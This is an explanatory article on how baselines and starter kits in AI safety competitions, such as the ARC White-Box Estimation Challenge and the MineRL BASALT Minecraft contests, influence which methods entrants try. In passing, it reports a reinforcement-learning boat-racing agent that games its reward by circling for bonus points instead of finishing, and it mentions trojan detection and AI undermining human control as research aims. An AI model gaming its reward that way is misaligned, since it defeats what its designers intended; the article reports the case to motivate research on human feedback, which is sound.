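# How baselines and starter kits in AI safety benchmarks shape which research gets done

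## What are baselines and starter kits, and what do they do in a research competition?

In a machine learning research competition, organisers publish a task, entrants submit methods for solving it, and a scoring program ranks the submissions. The competition usually uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing methods. Organisers also tend to supply a baseline, a reference method whose score they expect others to beat. They also provide a starter kit with the code, data loaders and example submission that an entrant needs to take part, and it may also include a baseline. AI safety researchers have used this format, for instance, to train Minecraft-playing agents from human feedback and to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a neural network.

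*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA was struggling to tell whether the AI projects it funded had made any progress. DARPA responded by publishing data for a concrete problem and scoring every system on data its builders had not seen. The modern version has four parts: a prediction problem, a split of the data into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a leaderboard, a public table ranking entries by score.

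The unseen portion is the held-out test. A score on it is an average over the test items, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which that average is a fair estimate of performance on new items: the test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Repeated submissions can gradually make an entrant's models depend on the test data. *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one entrant used a program to resubmit slightly altered versions of the same method five times a day. He finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private one, which used data that nobody had been able to probe. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge design roadmap*, think the practice of ranking finalists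 on fresh data has largely solved this problem. They rely on Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), who compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

### The score and the stated goal

A contest's stated goal, the research aim its organisers announce beforehand, can be very different from what its score measures, and fresh test data doesn't fix that. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes a long-run aim of answering questions such as whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, which running the system on many inputs may not reveal. But entrants receive the weights of small, untrained random networks and must estimate the average activation of each neuron within a fixed compute budget. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, ranks them by their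 squared error on the final layer, adjusted for the compute they used.

The Center acknowledges that this is a bet. It hopes that good methods for random networks will come first and that researchers can then adapt them to each step of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Here A includes the assumption that what works on random networks carries over to trained ones, which no leaderboard can establish.

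A narrow fix is a change that raises the score on the given tasks but is unlikely to work beyond them. For example, the organisers of a contest to spot phishing e-mail might happen to collect all the phishing messages in March and the legitimate ones in other months. A detector that reads the date would then score very well, even on the held-out messages, but would be useless on e-mail sent in April.

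### Three jobs for one piece of code

A baseline's most familiar use is as a yardstick. Netflix once offered a million dollars for improving on its in-house recommendation method, and the winning team beat that method by about 10%, according to Escalante and Kruchinina in *Academic Competitions*. Marot and colleagues describe a related measure, "modelling difficulty", which is the best entrant's score minus the baseline's. This measure is useful, but a weaker baseline increases it even if the entries are no better. The comparison also requires enough test items. For classification, Escalante and colleagues' rule of thumb is 100 divided by the best entry's error rate, so a contest whose winner has a 10% error rate needs about 1,000 items.

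A baseline can also be code to start from. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, recommend documenting the baseline in a starter kit because this lowers the barrier to entry. But not every kit includes a baseline method. According to *Create Example Algorithm*, a guide for organisers on the challenge-hosting platform Grand Challenge, the automatically generated kit only shows how to structure a valid submission, and organisers have to add a method themselves to turn it into a baseline. The organisers of one NeurIPS contest declined to share their baseline code when Ag2S (2021), in *Can we get the Code of baseline*, asked for it after getting terrible results. They pointed to the kit and a tutorial instead, which left entrants with a score to beat and a submission template but no method to copy.

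Entrants may also take a baseline as an example of what the organisers want. The Alignment Research Center allows any method in its contest but says it strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling inputs altogether. The estimator that AIcrowd bundles with the contest doesn't sample either. It uses mean propagation, which passes averages through the network layer by layer. An entrant could reasonably take this as a hint to avoid sampling, though whether many do is a guess. This effect is harder to document than those of the yardstick and the starting code, which leave traces in scores and submissions.

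### Four ways to be weak

A baseline is weak if a well-tuned standard method or a simple alternative would easily beat it on the same task. A baseline can be weak in several different ways. Suppose half the messages in the phishing contest are phishing, so guessing gets 50% right, and a new entry scores 80%. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Fault in the baseline | Its score | What the organisers left out | Score of that |
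|---|---|---|---|
| Badly tuned | 68% | The same network after a proper search over its settings | 84% |
| Out of date | 72% | A method from the year before the contest | 88% |
| No obvious simple rival | 75% | A rule that counts the links in each message | 85% |
| Below the random floor | 46% | Flipping a coin | 50% |

The new entry beats all four baselines, but it loses to the missing comparison in every row except the last. In that row, an entrant learns nothing about what works, and even one who guesses at random can claim an improvement.

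None of these faults is rare. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported a result for at least one method that was well below a value already on record for that method. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that papers written by AI agents rely mainly on older or easier baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 published deep-learning studies, and in 12 of them the typical simple baseline matched or beat the deep-learning method.

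The random baseline is the score from guessing or acting at random, and it serves as the lowest reference point for other scores. Escalante and colleagues reprint a proposal for a NeurIPS 2022 contest on classifying images from a handful of examples, and its preliminary results show why organisers should report this baseline. Random guessing had an overall accuracy of 0.14. A naive approach, which trained one network on all the available data, scored 0.16, and MAML, a well-known method for learning from few examples, scored 0.17. On pictures of dog breeds, the naive approach scored 0.10, below the 0.15 for guessing. Only prototypical networks, another established method, did much better than guessing, with a score of 0.38. Without the random baseline, an entrant could not have known that MAML was only slightly better than guessing.

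A strong baseline performs close to the best that known methods can achieve on the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calls a baseline strong if researchers tuned it with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) likewise recommends giving both equal attention. A carefully tuned old method can meet this standard of effort while performing far worse than the best known methods.

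The organisers of a NeurIPS 2020 contest on predicting how well trained networks handle new data defined a "weak" baseline, VC-dimension, which is a classical measure of how flexible a model is, and a "strong" one, the true answer with noise added, which they expected few entrants to beat. An entrant, zhanyu (2020), pointed out in *About the weak and strong baselines* that the starter kit contained neither, only three other measures, one of which had a bug. An organiser fixed the bug and posted the VC-dimension code, but explained that they could not supply the strong baseline because it would give submissions access to the right answers. The baseline in a contest proposal may therefore differ from the one entrants first receive in the starter kit, which is the one that could plausibly shape their work.

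### From proposal to retrospective paper

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading machine-learning conference with a competition track that began in 2017. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 contests for the track's tenth edition. Its call for proposals required organisers to supply a clear scientific question, freely available data, an evaluation that fits both the question and real-world performance, fair rules, a schedule and a plan for attracting entrants. NeurIPS lists "baseline availability" among the things reviewers consider, without further detail. In its reviewing guidelines, it tells reviewers to check that baselines are "available and credible" and to look for safeguards against gaming the score. The guidelines don't define "credible", so a baseline that runs properly but is badly tuned could still qualify.

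Stolovitzky and colleagues advise a dry run before launch, in which the organisers or mock participants attempt the task. The organisers can use it to settle the data split and the metric, check whether a trivial approach would solve the problem, and produce the baseline, ideally from the current state of the art. Escalante and colleagues prefer a range of baselines, from simple to sophisticated, with a large difference in score between them. If the sophisticated method barely beats the simple one, the task may be too easy, or too hard for any known method.

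An open phase follows, with a public leaderboard and a cap on submissions, and then a final phase on fresh test data. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, one of the 16 contests for 2026, has a typical timetable. Entrants must judge whether a language model solves an olympiad mathematics problem robustly or relies on a spurious pattern. The organisers planned to release validation data and baselines on 1 July, with a two-week warm-up and a main phase until 25 October. They set aside about two weeks in November to check results and technical reports before the December workshop. Organisers sometimes also change the task between phases. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in that contest went from 256 neurons wide to 1,024 and from 32 layers deep to 16, which disadvantages methods that suit only one shape.

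Finally, the organisers write a retrospective paper describing what entrants did. At NeurIPS, they can submit it either to the Evaluations & Datasets track, which reviews it by the same standards as any other submission, or to a dedicated volume that guarantees acceptance after a light review. Retrospectives are often the only detailed record of a contest, but organisers have an interest in its success, so the counts and scores they report deserve more trust than their judgements of how well it went.

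### Academic contests, and two questions about them

Escalante and Kruchinina define an academic competition as one that aims to answer a scientific question by crowdsourcing. A company running an industrial contest wants an economic advantage, usually in the form of a complete solution to a business problem, and often keeps the data and the winning code private. They admit that the line between the two is blurry, but the distinction affects how a winning entry is judged. A company will be happy with a heavily tuned off-the-shelf model that contains no new idea if it earns more money, whereas Escalante and Kruchinina list that outcome as a pitfall in an academic contest. They also recommend strong baselines and starter kits to guard against stagnation, where a task is too hard or too dull for anyone to make progress. But these could also encourage entries with no new ideas, by giving everyone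 the same off-the-shelf model to tune.

AI safety contests are mostly academic, since their organisers announce research aims. That raises the questions of whether supplied baselines change what people try and whether winning entries advance the stated goal. Marot and colleagues include similar questions in their template for retrospective papers, suggesting that organisers ask whether most solutions derived from a published baseline and whether entrants solved the intended problem.

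The most direct evidence of a baseline's influence is a count of the entries that built on it. Marot and colleagues give an example from TrackML, a contest on reconstructing particle tracks. Its organisers compared the solutions of 16 entrants, most of them from the top of the leaderboard, and found a cluster of six that were highly optimised versions of the starting kit. The top four entrants used other approaches, two of them with methods from particle physics. We can't tell from this count what the six would have done without the kit, and perhaps some would never have entered.

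Comparing editions of the same contest gives better evidence of a baseline's effect if the organisers changed the baseline in between. But they usually changed the task, the prizes or the rules too, and a year of general progress in the field makes the effect even harder to isolate. Experiments can isolate the effect by randomly choosing which participants get a starting solution, but the tasks may not be much like safety research.

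Most of the evidence that a contest has met its stated goal has to come after it ends, from whether a winning method works on tasks its developers never tuned it for and whether other researchers adopt it. Adoption takes time, and researchers may choose a method as much for its convenience as for its merit. Prizes are even weaker evidence, because most of them reward the score. The Alignment Research Center's contest plans to award $100,000, with $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the submission that most advances the Center's research agenda. The score also counts in judging the $20,000 prize.

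## How could a supplied baseline change what entrants work on?

A baseline could influence an entrant's choice of method in at least four ways. It reduces the work needed to enter, draws the entrant's attention to one worked solution, gives clues about what the organisers want, and sets the level from which people measure improvement. Weak and strong baselines have different effects in each case, and some of the effects counteract each other.

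### Four mechanisms

Most obviously, a supplied baseline changes how much work an idea takes. A starter kit does much of the groundwork for entrants, so more people should enter, and they should get a first score sooner. A data loader is useful for almost any idea, but the baseline's model and training code mostly help entrants whose idea resembles the baseline, so extending the baseline takes less work than trying something else. A strong baseline should keep more entrants close to it, because anyone who drops it also gives up a high score that may have taken the organisers months to reach. Entrants have little reason to stay with a weak baseline, since it saves them effort on a method that scores badly.

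People who have seen an example solution tend to reproduce its features, often without realising it, a psychological effect that researchers who study designers call "design fixation". An entrant could delete all of the baseline's code and still keep its way of framing the problem. If entrants copy without judging what they copy, a weak baseline does more harm than a strong one, because they reproduce its faults too. A strong baseline has features more worth copying, but entrants would still explore fewer alternatives.

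A baseline may also signal which methods the organisers consider promising. Entrants may read it this way because they know the organisers have usually thought about the problem for longer. A strong baseline is fairly good evidence of what the organisers favour, since somebody put effort into it. A weak one is ambiguous, because entrants could take it either for a minimum to beat or for the kind of method the organisers have in mind. The signal should matter more for a research prize, where people judge the entries, than for a leaderboard prize, where a program does.

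Finally, people often describe a result by its margin over the baseline. This margin matters when an entrant writes a paper or the organisers report how much progress their contest produced, though it doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard. If the baseline is weak, an entrant can claim a large improvement just by correcting its obvious faults. A strong baseline has few such faults, so anyone who wants a large margin has to find something new, with a high risk of getting no improvement at all.

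### A worked illustration

In this example with invented numbers, an entrant has time for one project. They can extend the baseline, which is certain to add 5 points, or try a new approach, which is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. If the baseline scores 20, the new approach has a 75% chance of beating the extension's 25. If the baseline scores 80, that chance falls to 15%, because the extension now scores 85.

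That assumes the entrant can finish the new approach before the deadline. The table adds two cases in which they can't.

| State of the new approach at the deadline | Chance of beating the extension, baseline of 20 | Chance of beating the extension, baseline of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 75% | 15% |
| Working, at half its eventual score | 50% | 0% |
| Not working yet | 0% | 0% |

Where rank decides the prize, a weak baseline favours new approaches only if the contest is long enough to develop them. If the new approach takes four months and the contest lasts three, sensible entrants will extend the supplied baseline instead. The weak baseline then leads to the worst result, a winning entry that scores 25 and contains no new idea.

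The 15% chance is also less discouraging when many people enter. Suppose seven people enter against the baseline of 80, all of them extend it, and the organisers break the seven-way tie by lot. Each has about a 14% chance of winning, so any one of them would do slightly better by switching to the new approach. The organisers have even more reason to want people to switch, because if ten entrants each tried a different new approach with the same odds, the chance that at least one would beat 85 would be about 80%.

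Credit could instead depend on the margin, with an entrant earning one unit for each point above the baseline and nothing for falling short. With the baseline of 20, the new approach earns 32 units on average and the extension earns 5, so the new approach is still better. With the baseline of 80, the new approach earns only 2 on average, and the extension is better.

A weak baseline usually leaves room for much more easy improvement, though, so it's unrealistic to fix the extension's gain at 5 points. Suppose the organisers' method scores 20 only because nobody tuned it, and an afternoon's tuning would bring it to 60. Under credit by margin, tuning it earns a certain 40 units, which is more than the new approach's average of 32. If the organisers had done the tuning themselves and published 60 as the baseline, a further extension would earn 5 units and the new approach would earn 8 on average,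 so entrants would have more reason to try the new approach. Under ranking, the organisers' tuning makes little difference, since the new approach beats a score of 60 in 40% of cases and a score of 65 in 35%.

The example is simplified. Real entrants don't know the odds, and their new ideas often borrow from the baseline. It also assumes the aim is a higher score, but in a safety contest the new approach might be useful even if it loses.

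### When entrants can read each other's code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) report the experiment closest to this question in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, for a two-week contest to write an algorithm that annotates genomic sequences. The problem came from Harvard Medical School, and a program scored each submission on speed and accuracy. Boudreau and Lakhani matched the members by skill rating and then randomly assigned them to three groups of 244 or 245 people.

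Members of the closed group could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, everyone could read the full source code of every submission as soon as it came in. The mixed group followed the closed rules for a week and then the open ones. Three experts read the code and recorded which of ten elementary techniques each submission used, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each distinct combination of techniques as one approach.

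| Outcome | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Top final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group made less effort and tried fewer approaches than the closed group, but its winning entry was far better. Its active members reported working 10 hours on average, against 14 in the closed group. Of these members, 30 of 33 read other people's code, opening about 34 submissions each. The benefit went to the better entrants, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

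It's harder to say whether reading code narrowed the search. The closed group submitted three times as often, so it would naturally turn up more approaches, and Boudreau and Lakhani concede that lower effort in the open group may explain part of the difference. Relative to its number of submissions, the open group tried more approaches. Better evidence of narrowing is that two submissions picked at random from the open group had about a 15% chance of using the same approach, compared with 10% in the closed group. Individual entrants in the open group also tried slightly fewer approaches, 1.67 on average against 1.96. Every submission in the open group used an approach whose best score, across the whole experiment, was above the median.

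The experiment has two weaknesses. Each set of rules was tested on only one group, so a single brilliant entrant could have affected a whole group's results, although the mixed group's results fell between the other two on most measures. The prizes also differed, because the top five entrants in the closed group received all the money, while in the open group half of it went to people whose code the top five said they had used. The drop in effort could therefore come from the smaller prizes for winning, the fear of being copied, or both.

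Entrants in the open group had something like a strong baseline that kept improving, which is closer to the notebooks people share during Kaggle contests than to a starter kit. The loss of effort probably doesn't carry over to starter kits, because nobody loses a prize when others copy the organisers' code. The clustering might well carry over, because entrants only need to see a method that works.

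The higher top score is the result that applies least well to the Alignment Research Center's contest on random networks. Harvard wanted a fast and accurate algorithm, and the score measured speed and accuracy, so everyone benefited from converging on the best-scoring approach. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, the score is a much less direct measure of the aim, and entrants who quickly converge on the best-scoring method could abandon one that would have worked better on trained networks. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the higher scores, and they worry that open disclosure could lock a field into a mediocre approach when the best one isn't already known.

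In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) review studies of crowdsourced design and similarly conclude that contests in which designers can see the leading submissions produce better but much less original work, on average, than blind contests. But designers can copy the look of a leading entry at a glance, whereas entrants in a machine learning contest have to understand a method well enough to run it.

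### When entrants can see only a score

Organisers who put their baseline's score on the leaderboard but withhold its code give entrants a target without an example to work from. The best evidence on the effect of visible scores comes from *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020). A public leaderboard might encourage entrants who see that more work could win, or discourage those who see that a rival is too far ahead. To find out which effect is larger, Lemus and Marshall fitted a model of entrants' decisions to 57 Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000, and used it to simulate the contests without a leaderboard. They estimate that the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% on average, mostly from the stronger entrants, and the top score by 1.7%.

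These estimates depend on the model, so Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois, with a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The leaderboard significantly increased both the number of submissions and the top score. In the Kaggle estimates, it helped more where the scores of strong entrants varied widely. They suggest this may happen when a problem can be solved in many ways, as in many safety contests, where researchers haven't settled on a standard method.

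We can't tell from either part of the study what the extra submissions contained. The 21% increase could be new ideas or the same model with slightly different settings, and a large rise in submissions with a tiny rise in the top score fits the second possibility at least as well. The study was also about rivals' scores, which start low and climb, whereas a strong baseline is there from the first day. In Lemus and Marshall's model, a high score on the leaderboard can lead other players to quit. A strong baseline could also put off newcomers, which would offset some of the gain in entrants from its code, but they didn't test this.

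The timing of the information may matter too. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) work out mathematically which contest would draw the most total effort. In their model, the organiser of that contest withholds all feedback during an early phase and then reveals each success immediately. The model doesn't cover the choice of method. But Boudreau and Lakhani's mixed group, whose members worked alone for a week before they could read any code, tried almost as many approaches as the closed group and had a better top score. Because this was a single group, the result is only a hint that releasing code late might preserve some variety.

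### Fixation on a worked example

Jansson and Smith (1991) were the first to study design fixation experimentally. According to *Using Precedents in a Design Task*, they gave engineering design students an hour to come up with as many solutions as they liked to a simple design problem. Some students received only a written statement of the problem, while others also got a picture of an example solution. The experimenters had listed the example's characteristic features in advance and counted how many reappeared in the students' designs. Students who had seen the picture reproduced significantly more of these features, including some that were obvious flaws for the task. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* that both groups produced a similar number of designs.

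This result is relevant to weak baselines because the students copied flaws. If entrants behave like these students, a careless choice in the organisers' code, such as throwing away part of the data, could remain in many entries.

Later work found that the effect depends on who sees which example. Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation effects*, repeated the experiment with designers from several disciplines and a second example. They found clear fixation only when both the discipline and the example were the same as in the original study. Purcell and Gero (1996) then found it in mechanical engineers but not in industrial designers, and suggested that industrial designers learn in training to avoid existing solutions. In one of their experiments, only a familiar example caused fixation. Entrants in a machine learning contest usually share the organisers' training, and the baseline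 is often a standard method that they know well. These results suggest that entrants are more like the mechanical engineers, though none of the studies involved writing code.

Fixation isn't always bad for the result. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas covered fewer categories. Their ideas were also more novel, and the more they copied, the better the quality. Sio and colleagues think an example can lead people to explore one part of the problem more deeply. The benefits were largest when people saw a single, uncommon example. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed that some types of example restrict people's ideas while others stimulate them.

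This complicates the usual view that baselines limit creativity. An unusual baseline might lead entrants to explore a method they would never have considered, while a standard one might just confirm their existing plans. This also fits poorly with Escalante and colleagues' advice to supply a range of baselines, although they give that advice to help organisers judge how hard the task is, not to influence entrants' ideas.

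Students in the fixation experiments get no feedback on a bad feature, whereas a contest entrant who copies a bad choice from the baseline can change it and see the score improve. Over several months, this should remove many of the copied faults that lower the score. It won't remove assumptions that don't affect the score, such as that a trojan's trigger is always a small patch in the corner of an image. If the test set contains only triggers of that kind, entrants have no reason to question the assumption, and their methods may fail on other triggers.

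### Fixation when AI does some of the work

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether Midjourney, an AI image generator, helps people move away from an example they have been shown. They showed 60 participants an example with 14 distinctive features, then asked them to sketch as many avatars for a chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Some participants had no help, some could use Google's image search, and some could use Midjourney. Those with Midjourney copied the most features from the example. They also produced fewer sketches than participants with no help, and their ideas were less varied and less original. Some of them moved away from the example but then fixated on the AI's images.

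The image generator was a 2023 version, and sketching is very different from writing a detector. But De Freitas and colleagues give more general reasons to expect similar results with language models: a model's early outputs anchor its later ones, and separate sessions tend to produce similar ideas because they draw on the same training. Many entrants now have AI agents write their code. If a hundred of them give the same starter kit to similar agents, their entries could be close to the baseline and to each other even if no human entrant reads the baseline's code. This is speculation, but organisers could test it cheaply by running agents on the task with and without the baseline and comparing the methods they choose.

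Agents may also be easier than people to steer toward more varied ideas. De Freitas and colleagues cite work in which researchers had a model list short ideas, then revise them to be bolder and more distinct before developing any. This made the model's ideas considerably more diverse, but the same instruction had almost no effect on the diversity of people's ideas.

### Copying what the organisers seem to like

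Copying can also be deliberate. For *Adopting Seekers’ Solution Exemplars in Crowdsourcing Ideation Contests*, Koh (2019) ran one contest to name a company and another to design banner advertisements, and varied the examples that a fictional client said it liked. Entrants copied more when they saw more examples and when the examples were more varied. Koh's explanation is that entrants copy both to match the client's preferences and to save effort. A more attractive prize strengthened the effect of the number of examples and weakened the effect of their variety.

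Koh then ran the advertisements in a real campaign, and those that borrowed more from the examples got more clicks. The advantage was smaller for designers with more experience in the field, presumably because borrowing meant giving up good ideas of their own. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Seeker Exemplars and Quantitative Ideation Outcomes in Crowdsourcing Contests*, showing entrants examples either reduced the number of ideas they looked for, shortlisted and submitted, or made no difference. Entrants who submitted fewer ideas also tended to submit worse ones.

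Given the finding about variety, organisers who supply several baselines to free entrants from any single one could see more copying overall, even if the copies are spread over more methods. But winning a naming contest depends partly on pleasing the client, and a contest ranked by a program has no client. Entrants in that kind of contest have reason to copy a baseline only to save effort or because they believe it points to a method that works.

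These motives are hard to tell apart by looking at submissions. The six TrackML entrants who submitted optimised versions of the starting kit may have wanted to save time, trusted the organisers' judgement, or never thought of anything else. The count of teams that extended the supplied code in the 2021 Minecraft contest doesn't show their motives either. A contest with prizes for both research and leaderboard rank would allow a better test of signalling. If entrants copy the baseline to please the organisers, those aiming for a research prize should stay closer to it than those who only want to top the leaderboard.

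## Did the Minecraft human-feedback contests get the research they asked for?

The organisers of the MineRL BASALT contests got part of the research they asked for. They ran the contests at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 to promote learning from human feedback, or training a system from demonstrations, comparisons or other human signals instead of a programmed reward. Entrants produced plenty of work on copying human demonstrations but little on other kinds of feedback, and both winning teams scripted the hardest steps by hand.

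Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argue that a programmed reward is usually only a rough proxy for what its designer wants. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. They hoped better use of human feedback would help AI systems do what people intend and help regulators who can't define "fair" or "safe" in code.

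### Four tasks without a reward function

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore an open world and build things out of blocks. The organisers set agents four tasks in it, each described in a few sentences of English. The tasks were to find a cave, to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen up a pair of animals next to a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

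Human judges watched two videos of different agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, turned these decisions into scores. It treats each agent's skill as a bell curve, with an average and an uncertainty, and adjusts the curve after every comparison. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

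Here x is the agent's average rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these ratings across agents. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike. A team's final score is its average over the four tasks. This score depends on who else entered, so scores from 2021 and 2022 aren't comparable.

Entrants could use almost any method, as long as they didn't extract hidden information from the game. Shah and colleagues reasoned that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems either. They hoped that scoring entries on all four tasks would encourage general methods over hard-coding. To check the top entries, the organisers retrained them with up to four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback from people they hired. A team could therefore submit a method that asks humans to compare an agent's attempts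 while it trains.

### A baseline that copies people

The baseline was behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy human demonstrations. Given a frame from a recorded game, the network predicts which keys the player pressed at that moment. It is simple to train, but a small mistake can take it somewhere the players never went, where it has no examples to copy and makes further mistakes.

A clone also tends to miss rare but essential actions. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset based on the contests, reports that the waterfall demonstrations last 84 seconds on average, or nearly 1,700 frames. If pouring the water takes a single frame, a clone that never pours it can still match the human on more than 99.9% of frames. According to Shah and colleagues, the 2021 baseline went and stood near waterfalls but didn't usually create any.

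The starter kit included the baseline in a form that entrants could submit unchanged. The list of links on AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the 2021 contest page, began by inviting people to copy the baseline code and train an agent "in a couple of hours". VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* quotes Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, saying that the baseline had "lots of obvious flaws" which he hoped researchers would soon fix. An entrant could easily have taken this as a request to repair the baseline.

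Many teams built on the baseline code. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that only about five teams used their own method instead of modifying or extending the baseline, but they don't say out of how many. The share that built on the baseline would be about half if they meant the ten teams that submitted agents for all four tasks, or about 86% if they meant all 37 teams that the organisers later counted in the 2021 contest.

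Shah and colleagues mention several difficulties that may have discouraged more ambitious work. The submission system was awkward, even the easiest task was hard, and without a reward function teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different from it. Entrants who can't measure progress have good reason to stay close to code that already works, although nobody asked the teams whether this was why they did.

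### The winners of 2021

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

In 2021, seven of the ten teams in the full table beat the baseline, although the organisers' paper on the 2022 contest gives the number as ten. Apart from the top three, only one team beat the baseline by more than 0.11.

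KAIROS combined learned and scripted parts (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*). The team labelled 81,888 game images with tags such as "has_cave" and trained a network to recognise these situations. It then trained a second network to move around by imitating the demonstrations. A third component estimated the agent's position from its actions and Minecraft's known walking speed, and marked useful places on a map. A hand-written program used the tags and the map to decide what the agent should do next. For steps that KAIROS couldn't learn from the data, such as building the pen or the house, the program ran a fixed sequence of actions.

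Goecks and colleagues later tested how much each part of their agent contributed, using 268 comparisons by seven people. On a TrueSkill scale without the contest's normalisation, the full agent scored 25.5, behavioural cloning 20.3 and humans 32.6. A version that moved at random instead of using learned navigation scored 24.2. The uncertainty on each agent's score was about 1.4 or more, so the learned navigation made little detectable difference. But the random-movement version still used the image recogniser, which learned from human labels.

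The scripts helped most where the agent had to make something. On the waterfall task, the full agent scored 26.5 and cloning scored 15.2, while on the cave task their scores were almost equal. The contest scores have the same pattern. KAIROS won because of its waterfalls, and its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

The second-placed team, obsidian, used IQ-Learn for all four tasks, with only small changes between them. Behavioural cloning learns which action a human took, whereas IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value of each possible action so that the demonstrators' choices score well. These estimates imply both a reward and a way of acting. The agent learned from its own play as well as from the demonstrations. Obsidian also gave it a memory, which helped with behaviour that lasts many steps, such as swimming or staying near a waterfall after making it. The team used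 no human feedback beyond the supplied demonstrations.

NotYourRL's plan was the closest of the three to what people usually mean by learning from human feedback. The team planned to train a network on the demonstrations, have people compare pairs of short clips, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and use that model to improve the agent. It ran out of time to collect human judgements and replaced them with automatic rules: a human's clip beats the agent's, the agent's beats a random one, and a later clip beats an earlier one. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted only the network trained by imitation. The organisers still gave NotYourRL their prize for the most creative research.

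None of the top teams used live human feedback, so the ten hours on offer did not affect the top places. The ranking of the top three was also very uncertain. Shah and colleagues say another round of judging might have changed it, in which case obsidian's general method could have beaten the scripts.

### A much stronger starting point in 2022

For the second edition, the organisers narrowed the goal to fine-tuning from human feedback, which means adapting a large, already trained model. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS), they wanted to learn how to direct such models towards useful tasks that are hard to specify in code.

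They supplied OpenAI's VPT, a model introduced in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). OpenAI paid people to record themselves playing Minecraft and used the recordings to train a model to work out which keys a player is pressing in a video. It used this model to label about 70,000 hours of videos from the internet, then trained VPT to imitate the players in them, a method called behavioural cloning. The contest baseline fine-tuned VPT with more behavioural cloning, on demonstrations of the four tasks. In one of OpenAI's tests, this kind of fine-tuning only refined skills that the model already had.

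The scores below come from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
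| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

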